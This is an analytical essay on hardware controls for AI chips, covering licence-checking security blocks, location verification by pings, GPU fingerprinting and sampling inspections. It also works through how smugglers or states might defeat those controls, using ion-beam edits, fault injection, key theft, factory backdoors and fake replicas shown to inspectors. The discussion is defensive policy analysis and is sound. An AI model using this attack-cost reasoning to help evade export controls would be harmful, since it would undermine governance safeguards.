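The most direct way to raise *m* is to make the attacker repeat the same difficult job many times on each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across an AI chip. Each would independently check operating licences and control a simple but essential function, such as addition or routing data. If an attacker defeated one block, the functions controlled by the others would still produce errors.

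A block would start with an allowance of zero whenever the chip was switched on. It would generate a random number and send it to the licence issuer, who would sign a licence valid only for that number. The block would check the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then add to its allowance. Each operation would use up some of the allowance, and the block would stop performing operations when none was left. As in simpler licence schemes, the signing key would never be on the chip.

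The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each would need 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

Petrie's main concern is a covert project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 a chip. Suppose it tried to rewire the blocks with an ion beam, that it had to defeat half of the 10,000, and that each edit took an hour at $100. The machine time alone would cost $500,000 a chip, more than a smuggled B300 sells for. The edits would also have to be extremely reliable. If each had a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip undamaged, the chance that a chip would survive 5,000 of them is

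0.999<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 0.7%,

so the attacker would ruin about 150 chips for each one that worked. Petrie adds that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse for the latest chips anyway.

Fault injection is harder to assess. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks and a fault gets past any one of them 1% of the time, the success rate of each fault in Bliss. If the blocks failed independently and the attacker had to get past all of them at once, the chance of success would be 0.01<sup>1,000</sup>, effectively zero. But if each block stayed open after a successful fault, the attacker could defeat them one by one in about 100,000 attempts. At ten attempts a second, that would take less than three hours, though the attacker would have to start again as the allowances ran out. Petrie suggests adding circuits that detect such faults and reset the allowance, and checking licences at random times so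 that one disturbance can't hit many blocks together. How much the large number of blocks helps would depend heavily on how well those defences worked.

Repetition also doesn't protect against mistakes that all the blocks share. If the circuit that checks licences had a logical flaw, the same attack would work on every block of every chip. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, some with different cryptography and some with none. A manufacturer would also have to audit the layout for computing paths that bypass the blocks, because an attacker could rewrite programs to use only those paths.

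Stealing the signing key would also cause a class break, because the thief could issue unlimited licences. A signing error like the one that exposed Sony's PlayStation 3 key would be just as damaging. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to approve each signature, and giving each batch of chips a different key. Separate keys would limit *n* in the cost formula. If stealing a key cost $20 million and opened a million chips, the attacker would pay $20 a chip. If it opened a batch of only 1,000, the attacker would pay $20,000 a chip and have to steal another key for the next batch.

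All these figures are for a design that has not been built. Petrie expects that building it into chips would take years, and that replacing the chips already in use would take even longer. An earlier proposal of his would put operating licences in the firmware of existing chips, which would be much quicker but would leave single points of failure that an attacker could find.

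## Does a control fail if the break is detected?

An operating licence has to stop a smuggled chip from running, so it fails if someone gets the chip to run without a licence. A location check only has to reveal that a chip isn't where it should be, and a smuggler who disables the check may reveal that by doing so.

The same attack can therefore defeat one kind of control and trigger the other. Whether triggering a control does any good depends on the response, and makers of consumer products have a lot of experience with such responses.

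### Bans and revoked keys

In November 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360s from Xbox Live, its online gaming service. Press estimates ranged from 600,000 to a million consoles. The ban hurt owners who wanted to play online against their friends, because they had to buy another console. Everyone else could still play copied games offline, and some owners sold their banned consoles to buyers who didn't know about the ban.

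Nintendo can be more precise because every Switch and every game cartridge has its own certificate. If two consoles go online with the same cartridge certificate, someone has probably copied a cartridge, but it isn't obvious who. In 2025 a Switch 2 owner reported a ban after playing second-hand games, and Nintendo lifted it after seeing the sales listing. Similarly, a regulator who received answers from two places signed with the same chip's key would know that someone had probably copied the key, but it wouldn't be obvious who.

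These bans worked on customers who still wanted something from the company. Sony relied on this in 2026 when it made PlayStation 5 owners choose between jailbreaking and going online. The owner of a GPU in a private data centre needs very little from Nvidia once the chip is running. Nvidia could refuse to sell that owner more chips, which would worry a cloud company that plans to buy the next generation, but not a shell company set up for a single shipment.

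Blu-ray's system for blocking leaked keys, called revocation, got an early test in 2007, when hackers took keys from WinDVD, a program that played discs on PCs. The body that licenses the encryption revoked those keys in April, so WinDVD's users had to install an update before they could play newer discs. But hackers could decrypt the first of those discs about a week before they went on sale. Revocation also works only if the licensing body knows which key has leaked, so a pirate who keeps a stolen player key private and publishes only the keys to individual films is much harder to cut off.

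### How pay television fought back

Satellite television companies had more trouble detecting pirates because their broadcasts went only one way. DirecTV, an American satellite company, told the Los Angeles Business Journal that it could not tell whether a person was using a hacked smart card. The card went into the set-top box and worked out the keys for unscrambling the picture. *Copyright and DRM* explains that keeping this job on a card let a company recover from a hack by replacing the card instead of the whole box.

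A new card still cost several dollars per subscriber, and the companies didn't want to issue one more than once a year. If a card cost $5 and a subscriber paid $20 a month, replacing every card would take about 2% of a year's revenue. Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards by mid-1995, so replacing its cards was worth the cost if it stopped the pirates. But the pirates were selling copies of each new card within months.

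Between replacements, the companies attacked pirate cards over the air. They bought some, looked for any small difference from the genuine ones, and broadcast a calculation that exploited it, so that only genuine cards produced the right key. DirecTV's most famous attack came in January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) reported that it destroyed thousands of cards, while the Los Angeles Business Journal put the figure in the hundreds of thousands.

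The pirates recovered: Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* described dozens of websites offering workarounds, and DirecTV called its countermeasures "a short-term solution". But the countermeasures made piracy more expensive. According to the US Department of Justice, cards sold on the black market for about $325 to $425 each in 1999. If a $375 card stops working after a year, its owner has paid about $31 a month and has to find another.

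Some of the best detection used very little technology. One cable company advertised a free T-shirt but hid the phone number from its legitimate viewers, so the callers were the pirates' customers. The US Customs Service, with DirecTV's help, ran a website selling pirate cards. Customs sold 3,195 cards to dealers and 382 to individuals before DirecTV disabled them all in July 1999.

Sky's pursuit of a pirate called Chris Cary looks a lot like a chip-smuggling case. Cary paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse engineer Sky's card and sold copies through a front company in Ireland, where the copies were still legal. Sky's security consultants got a spy into the Dublin office, and she photocopied documents showing that Cary was really running the business from Britain. The British authorities didn't want to prosecute, so Sky brought a private prosecution and won. According to *Copyright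 and DRM*, the industry finally gained the advantage over pirates through cards that only a handful of laboratories could attack, consultancy deals with many of those laboratories, and relentless legal action.

To cancel a subscription, a company broadcast an order telling the subscriber's card to stop working, and hobbyists also built filters that kept the order from reaching the card. The filters would have been useless if every card had needed regular permission to keep working, but the companies could send only about ten such messages a second, far too few for five million subscribers. The internet doesn't have this limit, so a chip control can require regular answers from every chip and treat a missing answer as a warning.

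### Locating a chip

Ping-based location verification does this. (A ping is a short message that asks for a reply.) A full system would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer records the chip's public key before the sale, and the exporter records where the chip is going.
2. A landmark server near that place times the chip's signed reply to a random number.
3. The server repeats this and keeps the fastest reply, since congestion can only make a reply slower.
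4. Other landmarks do the same. Each one's fastest reply gives a circle, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.
5. The operator checks whether this area is small enough to confirm the recorded destination. If it isn't, or if the chip never replied, someone investigates.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometres of the landmark. This limit is tighter than one based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but an owner with a straight radio link to the landmark could get a reply back within a millisecond from farther away.

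A system like this can confirm that a chip is in the right place, but it will rarely prove that one is in the wrong place. The owner of a chip in Shenzhen can always add delay, so the circles around landmarks near Shenzhen will be large as well. The operator learns only that the system can't confirm the chip is near Kuala Lumpur. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that an unusually wide area can itself be grounds for suspicion.

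It also matters who does the measuring. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus describes a chip that works out its own location by contacting three Google servers. An owner with a private data centre could set up fake Google servers next to the chip. Best proposes that the servers prove their identity too.

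Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the geometry on rented GPUs. They timed signals from 169 measuring stations around the world to a machine with an Nvidia B200 chip. The results placed it within 44 kilometres of the data centre its provider advertised and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The nearest station got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 kilometres of that station. For an older machine with no station so close, the smallest radius was 298 kilometres. A data centre in Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a radius of 79 kilometres would be small enough to show that a chip there was not in China, but a radius of 298 kilometres wouldn't.

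One of the 169 stations recorded an impossibly fast reply, probably because its location was registered wrongly, and Alpay and Alpay had to discard it. A regulator would need stations whose locations it could trust. The test also timed replies from a network port on the server, not from the GPU itself, so a dishonest provider could have kept the port in one country and the GPU in another. A reply signed inside the GPU would close that gap.

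### The CSET study

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared pings with the alternatives in September 2026. Inspectors could visit data centres, owners could mail chips in or show them on video, and companies could use inventory software. Chips could also locate themselves by satellite or from the networks they connect to. The study found that only pings and visits were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The other methods all fell short on security. For example, satellite positioning can be fooled by a fake GPS signal, which IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes can cost as little as $200 to produce.

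Feldgoise explained the cost comparison in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team simulated more than ten million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, probably because a server can ping thousands of chips at almost no extra cost, whereas every visit needs people and plane tickets. But a failed ping only gives a reason to look for a chip, and an inspector can find it, so the study recommends using visits to follow up leads.

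It describes location verification as having "a feasible but non-trivial cost". In 2024, IAPS suggested that under $1 million might cover setting up a system and running it for several years. Its later estimate for the landmark servers alone ranged up to $12.5 million a year, which is only about what four smuggled B300 servers would sell for in China at the highest asking price.

According to the study, failed checks would give investigators leads, and smugglers would have to spend money on getting around the system. Investigators could use better leads. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counted evidence in indictments and press reports for nearly 300,000 smuggled chips, measured in H100 equivalents, by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total was 660,000, so more than half may have left no public trace. Feldgoise said the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that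 "exactly how much is unknowable".

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen write that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that limit its net value, and that these have had too little attention. One problem they try to fix is that nobody may know where a chip is supposed to be after it has changed hands several times. They want a single body to track every chip's intended location and, to avoid conflicts of interest, a certified third party to run the servers.

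Nvidia's own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, doesn't meet that last condition. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses reply times as well as data from the servers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, 2026). But a company that learns from its own tool that a large customer is cheating has a financial reason to delay acting on it.

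### Fingerprints instead of keys

A smuggler with a chip's stolen key could still fool a location check. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to remove this weakness by identifying chips from tiny manufacturing differences, which an attacker can't copy out of memory as they could a key.

Their program makes a GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Some units reach the counter faster than others, and the pattern of which ones get there first, over many rounds, differs from chip to chip. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its results for many seeds, which are numbers that change the conditions of the race. The verifier would later send the chip one of these seeds and use each seed only once, so the owner couldn't replay an old result.

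Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. They used eight of each ten runs as the reference and tried to match the other two against it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and using the better match of two runs raised this to 100%.

The perfect score came from so few chips that the method's true accuracy could be lower. The 95% confidence interval goes down to 98.5%, and at that accuracy a check of 10,000 chips would get 150 wrong. Nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints stay the same after years of heavy use, or after a trip in a hot lorry. Alpay and Alpay also report 100% accuracy with a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of the chip takes to reach memory, but they were telling apart two different models, which is easier than telling apart two chips of the same model. Their best evidence is on stability,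 since one chip's fingerprint barely changed during six hours at full load.

Timing is a bigger problem. Each run of Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds. They warn that an owner who gets the chip to finish early, for example by overclocking it (running it faster than its rated speed), can use the time saved to hide a longer journey for the signal. Finishing 1% early saves 29 milliseconds, enough for a round trip through fibre to a chip 2,900 kilometres away. That is farther than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres. Adding a fast signed ping alongside the fingerprint wouldn't fully solve this, because a decoy with the stolen key could answer the ping from nearby and pass the fingerprint request on to the real chip.

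### Counting chips in person

Twenty-nine milliseconds don't matter to an inspector standing next to the chip. Fingerprints might therefore be useful sooner for inspections, where they could show that a chip with the right serial number really is the one the manufacturer sold.

Inspectors don't need to test every chip. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and the owner has altered 1% of them. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

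1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%.

The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends on the share that the owner has altered, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, they need a sample of about three divided by that share. If the owner has altered 10% of the chips, a sample of 30 is enough. If the owner has altered only ten chips out of 10,000, or 0.1%, a sample of 300 has just a 26% chance of finding one, but the owner gains little from altering so few.

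The 95% chance depends on how accurate the test is and how widely the sample is spread across servers. If the test misses half of the altered chips in the sample, the chance falls to 78%. AI chips often come eight to a server, so inspectors in a hurry might open 38 servers and test every chip inside. If the owner altered whole servers, that amounts to only 38 independent draws, and the chance of success is 32%. Inspectors would do much better to test one chip in each of 300 servers.

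The inspectors must also choose the chips themselves and arrive without much warning. Rehman notes that nuclear inspections already work this way. It is less clear that anyone would inspect AI chips on this scale. An American inspector in Malaysia needs permission from the Malaysian government and the owner, and the Commerce Department has few people to send. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told Semiconductor Engineering that in-person inspections are possible but "don't really happen".

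### After the alarm

A chip can go silent for many innocent reasons. A group of 10,000 chips would have about 17 hardware faults a week at the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3. Owners also change their firewalls, move equipment and lose power. Suppose a system monitors 100,000 chips, and smugglers have stolen and silenced 1,000 of them. If 2% of the other 99,000 are silent in the same week, that adds 1,980 chips, so only about a third of the silent chips are stolen.

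The pattern of missing reports can help distinguish faulty chips from smuggled ones. Random faults are scattered across buyers, so if 500 chips from one buyer stop reporting in the same week, they are probably not broken, though the building may have lost its connection. A patient smuggler could avoid this pattern by removing 17 chips a week, or nearly 900 a year, and calling them faulty. Regulators could respond by requiring owners to hand over dead chips.

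Somebody also has to act once a break is detected. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations discusses Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that allegedly diverted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

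The Megaspeed case also supports one of the critics' best arguments, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, pointed out that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers in the region or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Megaspeed was a Singaporean company on paper, but McGuire notes that its anchor customer was the Chinese company Alibaba. Pings could confirm that the chips were in an approved data centre, but not who was using them. New American rules in November 2026 barred China from renting large quantities of restricted chips, and location checks can't enforce that ban.

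Hoefer, a government relations strategist, also argues that honest companies would bear most of the burden, in paperwork and in answering false alarms. Judging by the false-alarm arithmetic, this complaint seems fair. His claim that owners could route pings through proxy networks is less convincing, because a detour only adds delay. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace (2025) that mandatory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American supremacy in AI. Foreign buyers who dislike an American company checking on their hardware may look for another supplier. Pings reveal less than these buyers may fear, since they give only a rough location and no data from the chip, but distrust can lose sales even when it has little technical basis.

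Detection helps less the longer officials take to respond. Suppose 10,000 smuggled chips stop responding on the day they leave Malaysia, and investigators take six months to find out where they went. If the new owner needed three months to train a model, the model has been finished for three months, and copies could be anywhere. If the chips are in a Chinese data centre, American officials also can't go in and take them back.

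They can still stop the next shipment. If a shell company is buying 1,000 chips a month, closing it after two months instead of two years reduces its total from 24,000 chips to 2,000. The smugglers will set up another, but if each new one needs four months to win a supplier's trust and then lasts two, they get 2,000 chips every six months, a third of the old rate. But McGuire cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after a newly incorporated company took it over, when it had no customers and no experience of running data centres. If a replacement takes only four days, the smugglers still get about 940 chips a month. Tracking would then do little unless suppliers also vetted their buyers more carefully, which is what Hoefer wanted them to do.

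## Who would attack an AI chip, and how secure must it be?

Hobbyists, pirates and academic researchers made most of the public breaks of consumer devices. Some were brilliant, but few had much money, and none could call on a national laboratory. People who attack AI chips might have a government behind them. They would also need thousands of machines to run reliably for months, which console hackers never needed. The record of consoles and phones could therefore make chip controls look stronger or weaker than they are.

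### What makes AI chips harder to defend

A state can use methods that almost no one else can. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists rewiring a chip's circuits with an ion beam, removing its packaging to probe the wires, and reverse engineering the whole design. Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a state. That seems too confident at current prices. At $45,000 a chip, the illustrative cost of key extraction used earlier, 10,000 chips would cost $450 million, which a government might well pay. A government would probably run out of machines and skilled people before it ran out of money.

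A backdoor would avoid the problem of scale, because someone with access to the design, the factory or the packaging plant could add a hidden flaw to every chip in a production run. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states. Rohlf (2024), the security engineer who compares chip controls with DRM, also expects states to target the source code and the computers of the engineers who write it. Console hackers have sometimes benefited from leaks, but they had no intelligence agency to obtain the material for them.

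The stakes are also far larger for AI chips. Microsoft's engineers wanted an attack on the Xbox One to cost more than about $600. The highest Chinese asking price that Ferreira reported in November 2026, for a server with eight B300s, was at least $340,000 a chip above the American price. On 10,000 chips, that gap would come to at least $3.4 billion, and even a gap of $40,000 a chip would come to $400 million. A government might pay more than the market price for chips it wanted for military work. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mentions an allegation that the Chinese technology company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Although this would have been a purchase rather than a hack, a buyer able to hide an order that large could also pay for a laboratory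 to attack chips.

The owner of an AI chip usually also controls the building it is in, and can prepare the building before inspectors arrive. In 2026 US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the smugglers allegedly replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, and to check that the machines actually run.

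### What makes them easier to defend

Few people own a data-centre GPU, and those who do usually need it to run their workloads. Hobbyists can afford to take a games console apart, but a server with eight B300s costs more than most houses. Because so few hobbyists can attack these chips, there will probably be fewer public breaks than there are for consoles.

Fewer people will also be looking for flaws to report to the manufacturer. Hardware-security academics interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, said that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to test their products. Nvidia stated at the time that it had no bug bounty programme, and companies with one rarely offered more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw. A flaw that unlocked 10,000 smuggled B300s could be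 worth thousands of times as much to the chips' buyers.

Suppose a state's team has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw during a chip's first two years. If nobody else is looking, there is a 50% chance that the state ends up with a secret. If outside researchers independently have the same chance, and report what they find, the chance that only the state knows falls to

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

Consoles get this kind of help free, though their makers don't always enjoy it.

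A more dependable advantage for the defender is that an attacker needs many chips to work together for a long time. A jailbroken console is still useful if it crashes once every 100 days. If an attack made each GPU crash that often, a training run on 10,000 of them would crash about 100 times a day, or once every 14 minutes. Meta's larger Llama 3 run had only about four GPU faults a day. AI companies save their progress regularly so they can restart after a crash, but a run that stopped every 14 minutes would spend much of its time recovering.

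This helps most against attacks that disturb the chip's power supply or add parts to its circuit board, but a firmware change that deletes one check might never cause a crash. Some work also doesn't need the chips to cooperate closely. For example, if a server that answers users' questions fails, the others carry on. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, but better methods for training this way would make scattered or unreliable chips more useful.

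Owners also depend on the vendor's software. A GPU without drivers and programming tools is of little use to an AI company, and new models often need recent versions. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes using this dependence to make owners install fixes. A security module in each chip would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date. Sony has less power over PlayStation 5 owners, who can keep playing on old firmware if they stay offline. But software is easy to copy. A smuggler can get the vendor's tools from an honest customer and keep using an old version for as long as it meets their needs.

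An operating licence constrains the owner more, because the chip, unlike a DVD player, needs repeated approval to keep working. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that this discourages smuggling, since a diverted chip is not useful without continued approval. If licences last 90 days, a chip stolen at a random moment has 45 days left on average. The issuer can also refuse to renew a licence until the chip attests that it is running repaired firmware, which puts pressure on owners who would otherwise keep an old version.

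Once an attacker removes the chip's expiry check, a one-day licence is no better than a ten-year one. Short licences also put honest owners at risk, because their chips would stop working if the issuer's servers stayed down too long.

### Rohlf's near-perfect standard

Rohlf's essay responds to the CNAS report and a similar one from RAND, which both proposed that GPUs should need signed licences for some kinds of work. He thinks designers should assume that an adversary will find and exploit any flaw in such a system. He writes that the implementation "must be near perfect to provide long term value". He adds that repairs would be difficult because the adversary would have the chips.

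Rohlf also sets a more precise requirement, that the cost of an attack should grow at least linearly with the number of chips. Opening 10,000 chips should cost the attacker at least about 10,000 times as much as opening one. In the cost formula, this means that *m*, the cost of opening each chip, has to be high. His example of a failure is a memory bug in every chip that lets one piece of code open them all. In his better case, each chip has a unique key that the attacker can extract only by reverse engineering that chip with custom hardware.

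The two requirements aren't the same. A control with several known flaws could still meet the second if exploiting each flaw took days of laboratory work per chip, while a control whose only flaw was a firmware bug could be useless within a week. Rohlf is right to demand near perfection of anything that all the chips share, such as the boot code and the system for signing updates. The parts that an attacker has to defeat chip by chip only need to keep that work slow and expensive.

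His point about coverage is harder to answer. He argues that if some powerful GPUs lack the control, "there is no protection at all", because an adversary will use those. This overstates the problem, since the supply of uncontrolled chips is limited and each chip a smuggler can't use makes the rest more expensive. But uncontrolled chips would remain useful for years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that adding new security hardware to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, assuming manufacturers start immediately. Controls on American chips also wouldn't affect the chips that China makes for itself.

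Rohlf and CNAS disagree most directly about the iPhone. In a passage that Baker and colleagues quote, Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote that jailbreaks were common in the early to mid-2010s, but that public methods now worked only on phones with operating systems several years out of date. Rohlf accepts that the iPhone's Secure Enclave has largely resisted attack, but replies that an iPhone jailbreak does far less damage than a broken export control, so an adversary would invest far more in breaking the export control.

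He has a good point, although professional exploit sellers, as well as hobbyists, have attacked iPhones. One of those companies published usbliter8, the June 2026 boot ROM break. It works no matter how recently the owner updated the phone, so the CNAS passage is out of date. The iPhone shows that careful design can hold off well-paid specialists for years. But their customers mostly wanted the contents of particular phones, and nobody needed to open 10,000 at once and keep them running.

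Other security hardware has a worse record than the iPhone. Baker and colleagues call the history "mixed at best". They cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel module for storing keys, despite its high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing and secure start-up. One expert told the RAND team that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module (a device that guards keys) they had got hold of. They didn't always have to break the hardware, as the flawed banking software on the IBM 4758 showed.

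### Three settings and a gradual start

Aarne, Fist and Withers agree with Rohlf that existing security features aren't ready. Manufacturers usually didn't design them to resist a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the chip. But in their CNAS report, the level of security required depends on whether the setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial.

An American cloud company that follows domestic rules and has little to gain from cheating would be in a minimally adversarial setting. A covert adversary would like to cheat but has something to lose if caught, while an open adversary doesn't mind being caught. According to Petrie and Aarne, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify what a chip has already done, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of chips without leaving traces. To guarantee what a chip will do in future, the enclosure must also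 permanently disable the chip when someone attacks it. Otherwise, the owner could obey the rules for two years, then cut open every chip in plain view and use them freely.

A smuggled chip can pass from a covert adversary to an open one. A shell company in Malaysia that hopes to buy more chips next month is a covert adversary, because a failed location check can ruin its business. The Chinese company that ends up with the chips may be an open adversary, since it never expected to deal with the exporter again. The same chip might need only a tamper-evident seal in Malaysia but far stronger protection in China.

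CNAS recommends introducing controls in stages. Exporters could begin with a firmware update that adds an early form of operating licence to chips already bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident hardware would come next, for places inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of hardware would be harder to tamper with, so inspections would matter less. The government would base export permission partly on a chip's security features, and rely on a feature in riskier countries only after it had held up in safer ones. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading companies could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

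The plan gives engineers a chance to find mistakes before much depends on them. But chips in friendly data centres may not attract the attackers who would matter in hostile ones. A state that found a flaw in the first stage would do best to keep it secret until the United States relied on the control to allow more valuable exports, and then use it. Three years without a known attack in friendly data centres would therefore be poor evidence that the chips would be secure in a hostile one. The CNAS report also recommends hiring teams to attack the chips, paying bug bounties and offering a public prize for flaws in today's hardware. Those programmes would supply some of the missing hobbyists, and if the organisers recorded failed attempts as well as successes, they would learn how much effort a chip can withstand.

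Stronger protection has its own costs. Suppose that 100,000 chips have enclosures that destroy them when they sense an attack, and that 0.1% a year go off by accident. At $80,000 a chip, the owners lose

100,000 × 0.001 × $80,000 = $8 million

a year without anyone having attacked anything. A seal that merely changes its appearance would cost an inspector some time. Petrie and Aarne accordingly list rare false alarms and easy maintenance among their design requirements.

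### Evidence of tampering as the standard

Ansari turns this difference into a general standard, sorting attackers into commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. Companies would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and in the code that checks licences. Well-resourced groups could also use equipment they can buy to disturb a chip's power supply or measure its power use to extract secrets. Against both, a control has to make evasion cost more than compliance. Against a state, Ansari would settle for "tamper-evident assurance", meaning that an attack leaves traces someone can find later.

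The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material by keeping accounts of what governments declare, sending inspectors and watching sites remotely. It can't switch off a reactor from its headquarters. A determined government could expel the inspectors and use the material, but other governments would at least know that something was wrong.

This standard suits a treaty, because the countries that sign have agreed to inspections and presumably want the treaty to survive. It does much less for export controls, because no American inspector will see the broken seal on a chip smuggled into a private data centre in China.

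It also has a gap where Ansari sees the greatest danger from states. A seal shows whether someone has interfered with a chip since it left the factory, so a backdoor built in at the factory would leave the seal intact. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies hardware auditability as the biggest problem, meaning that it is hard to check that a chip is what its maker says it is. If every chip had the backdoor, inspectors would need to cut open only one, but they would have to recognise the backdoor among billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design among the problems that researchers still need to solve.

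### Six layers and Heim's cautions

Since any one check might fail, Baker and colleagues propose six that are largely independent. Their aim is to verify an international agreement on large-scale AI, which they define as work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The six layers are:

1. security features inside the AI chips, which could sign records of the work they have done
2. network taps, which would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips and show whether it matched the declared work
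3. sensors such as power meters, which could reveal that the chips were doing more than their owner had declared
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence agencies

Only the first layer relies on the chip to report accurately on itself. The taps and sensors would be separate devices that both countries had examined, and some versions could go onto existing chips. Replacing a faulty sensor would also be cheaper than replacing a faulty GPU. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

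The benefit of several layers depends on how independent they are. Suppose each has a 40% chance of detecting a violation. If all six work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.6<sup>6</sup> ≈ 95%.

But Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the first three layers until research has progressed substantially. The other three alone would give a 78% chance that at least one works. Those three might fail together, though, because a government that hides a data centre will choose its staff carefully and watch them closely. If the three always succeed or fail together, the chance drops to 40%. Countries could build all six layers, but so far only the three that rely on people are close to ready.

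Lennart Heim, who studies computing and AI policy and co-wrote the paper, has also urged caution elsewhere. Ansari quotes a 2024 paper he wrote with Girish Sastry and others, which called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". It also warned that training a model of a given ability takes less computing power each year. A control that covers only large clusters will therefore miss increasingly capable systems, even if nobody breaks it.

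Heim also warned, with Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, that intrusive oversight of computing could infringe civil liberties and that central control could entrench those who already have power. Better security makes this problem worse. If an operating licence is impossible to evade, its issuer can shut down a university that has displeased the government as easily as it can shut down a smuggler. This gives countries that import American chips a reason to object.

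Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise for treaties. A small, known group of a country's own chips would approve its licences, while the other side monitored every message to and from that group. Each country could then see how many chips its rival was running but could not turn them off. The compromise gives up enforcement to make the system more acceptable, which is reasonable if the purpose is to detect cheating.

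### How many chips may get away?

How secure a control has to be depends on how many compromised chips its users can tolerate. That number varies a great deal, whereas for films it is zero, because one unprotected copy supplies everyone.

Finding smuggled chips is the purpose for which a check can fail most often and still be useful. In 2025 AI Frontiers estimated that tens of thousands were smuggled each year, and Epoch AI's later median estimate was much higher, equivalent to 660,000 H100s in total by the end of 2025. A check that missed half of those would still have given investigators leads on the equivalent of 330,000 H100s. Avellar and Grunewald argue more generally that a check can be valuable even if people can evade it, as long as evasion becomes more expensive and someone follows up the leads.

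The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would have required no more than this. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the Act may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS. Much of Rohlf's argument is about licences that chips need in order to work, so it applies less to this bill than to the stricter one Representative Foster is planning.

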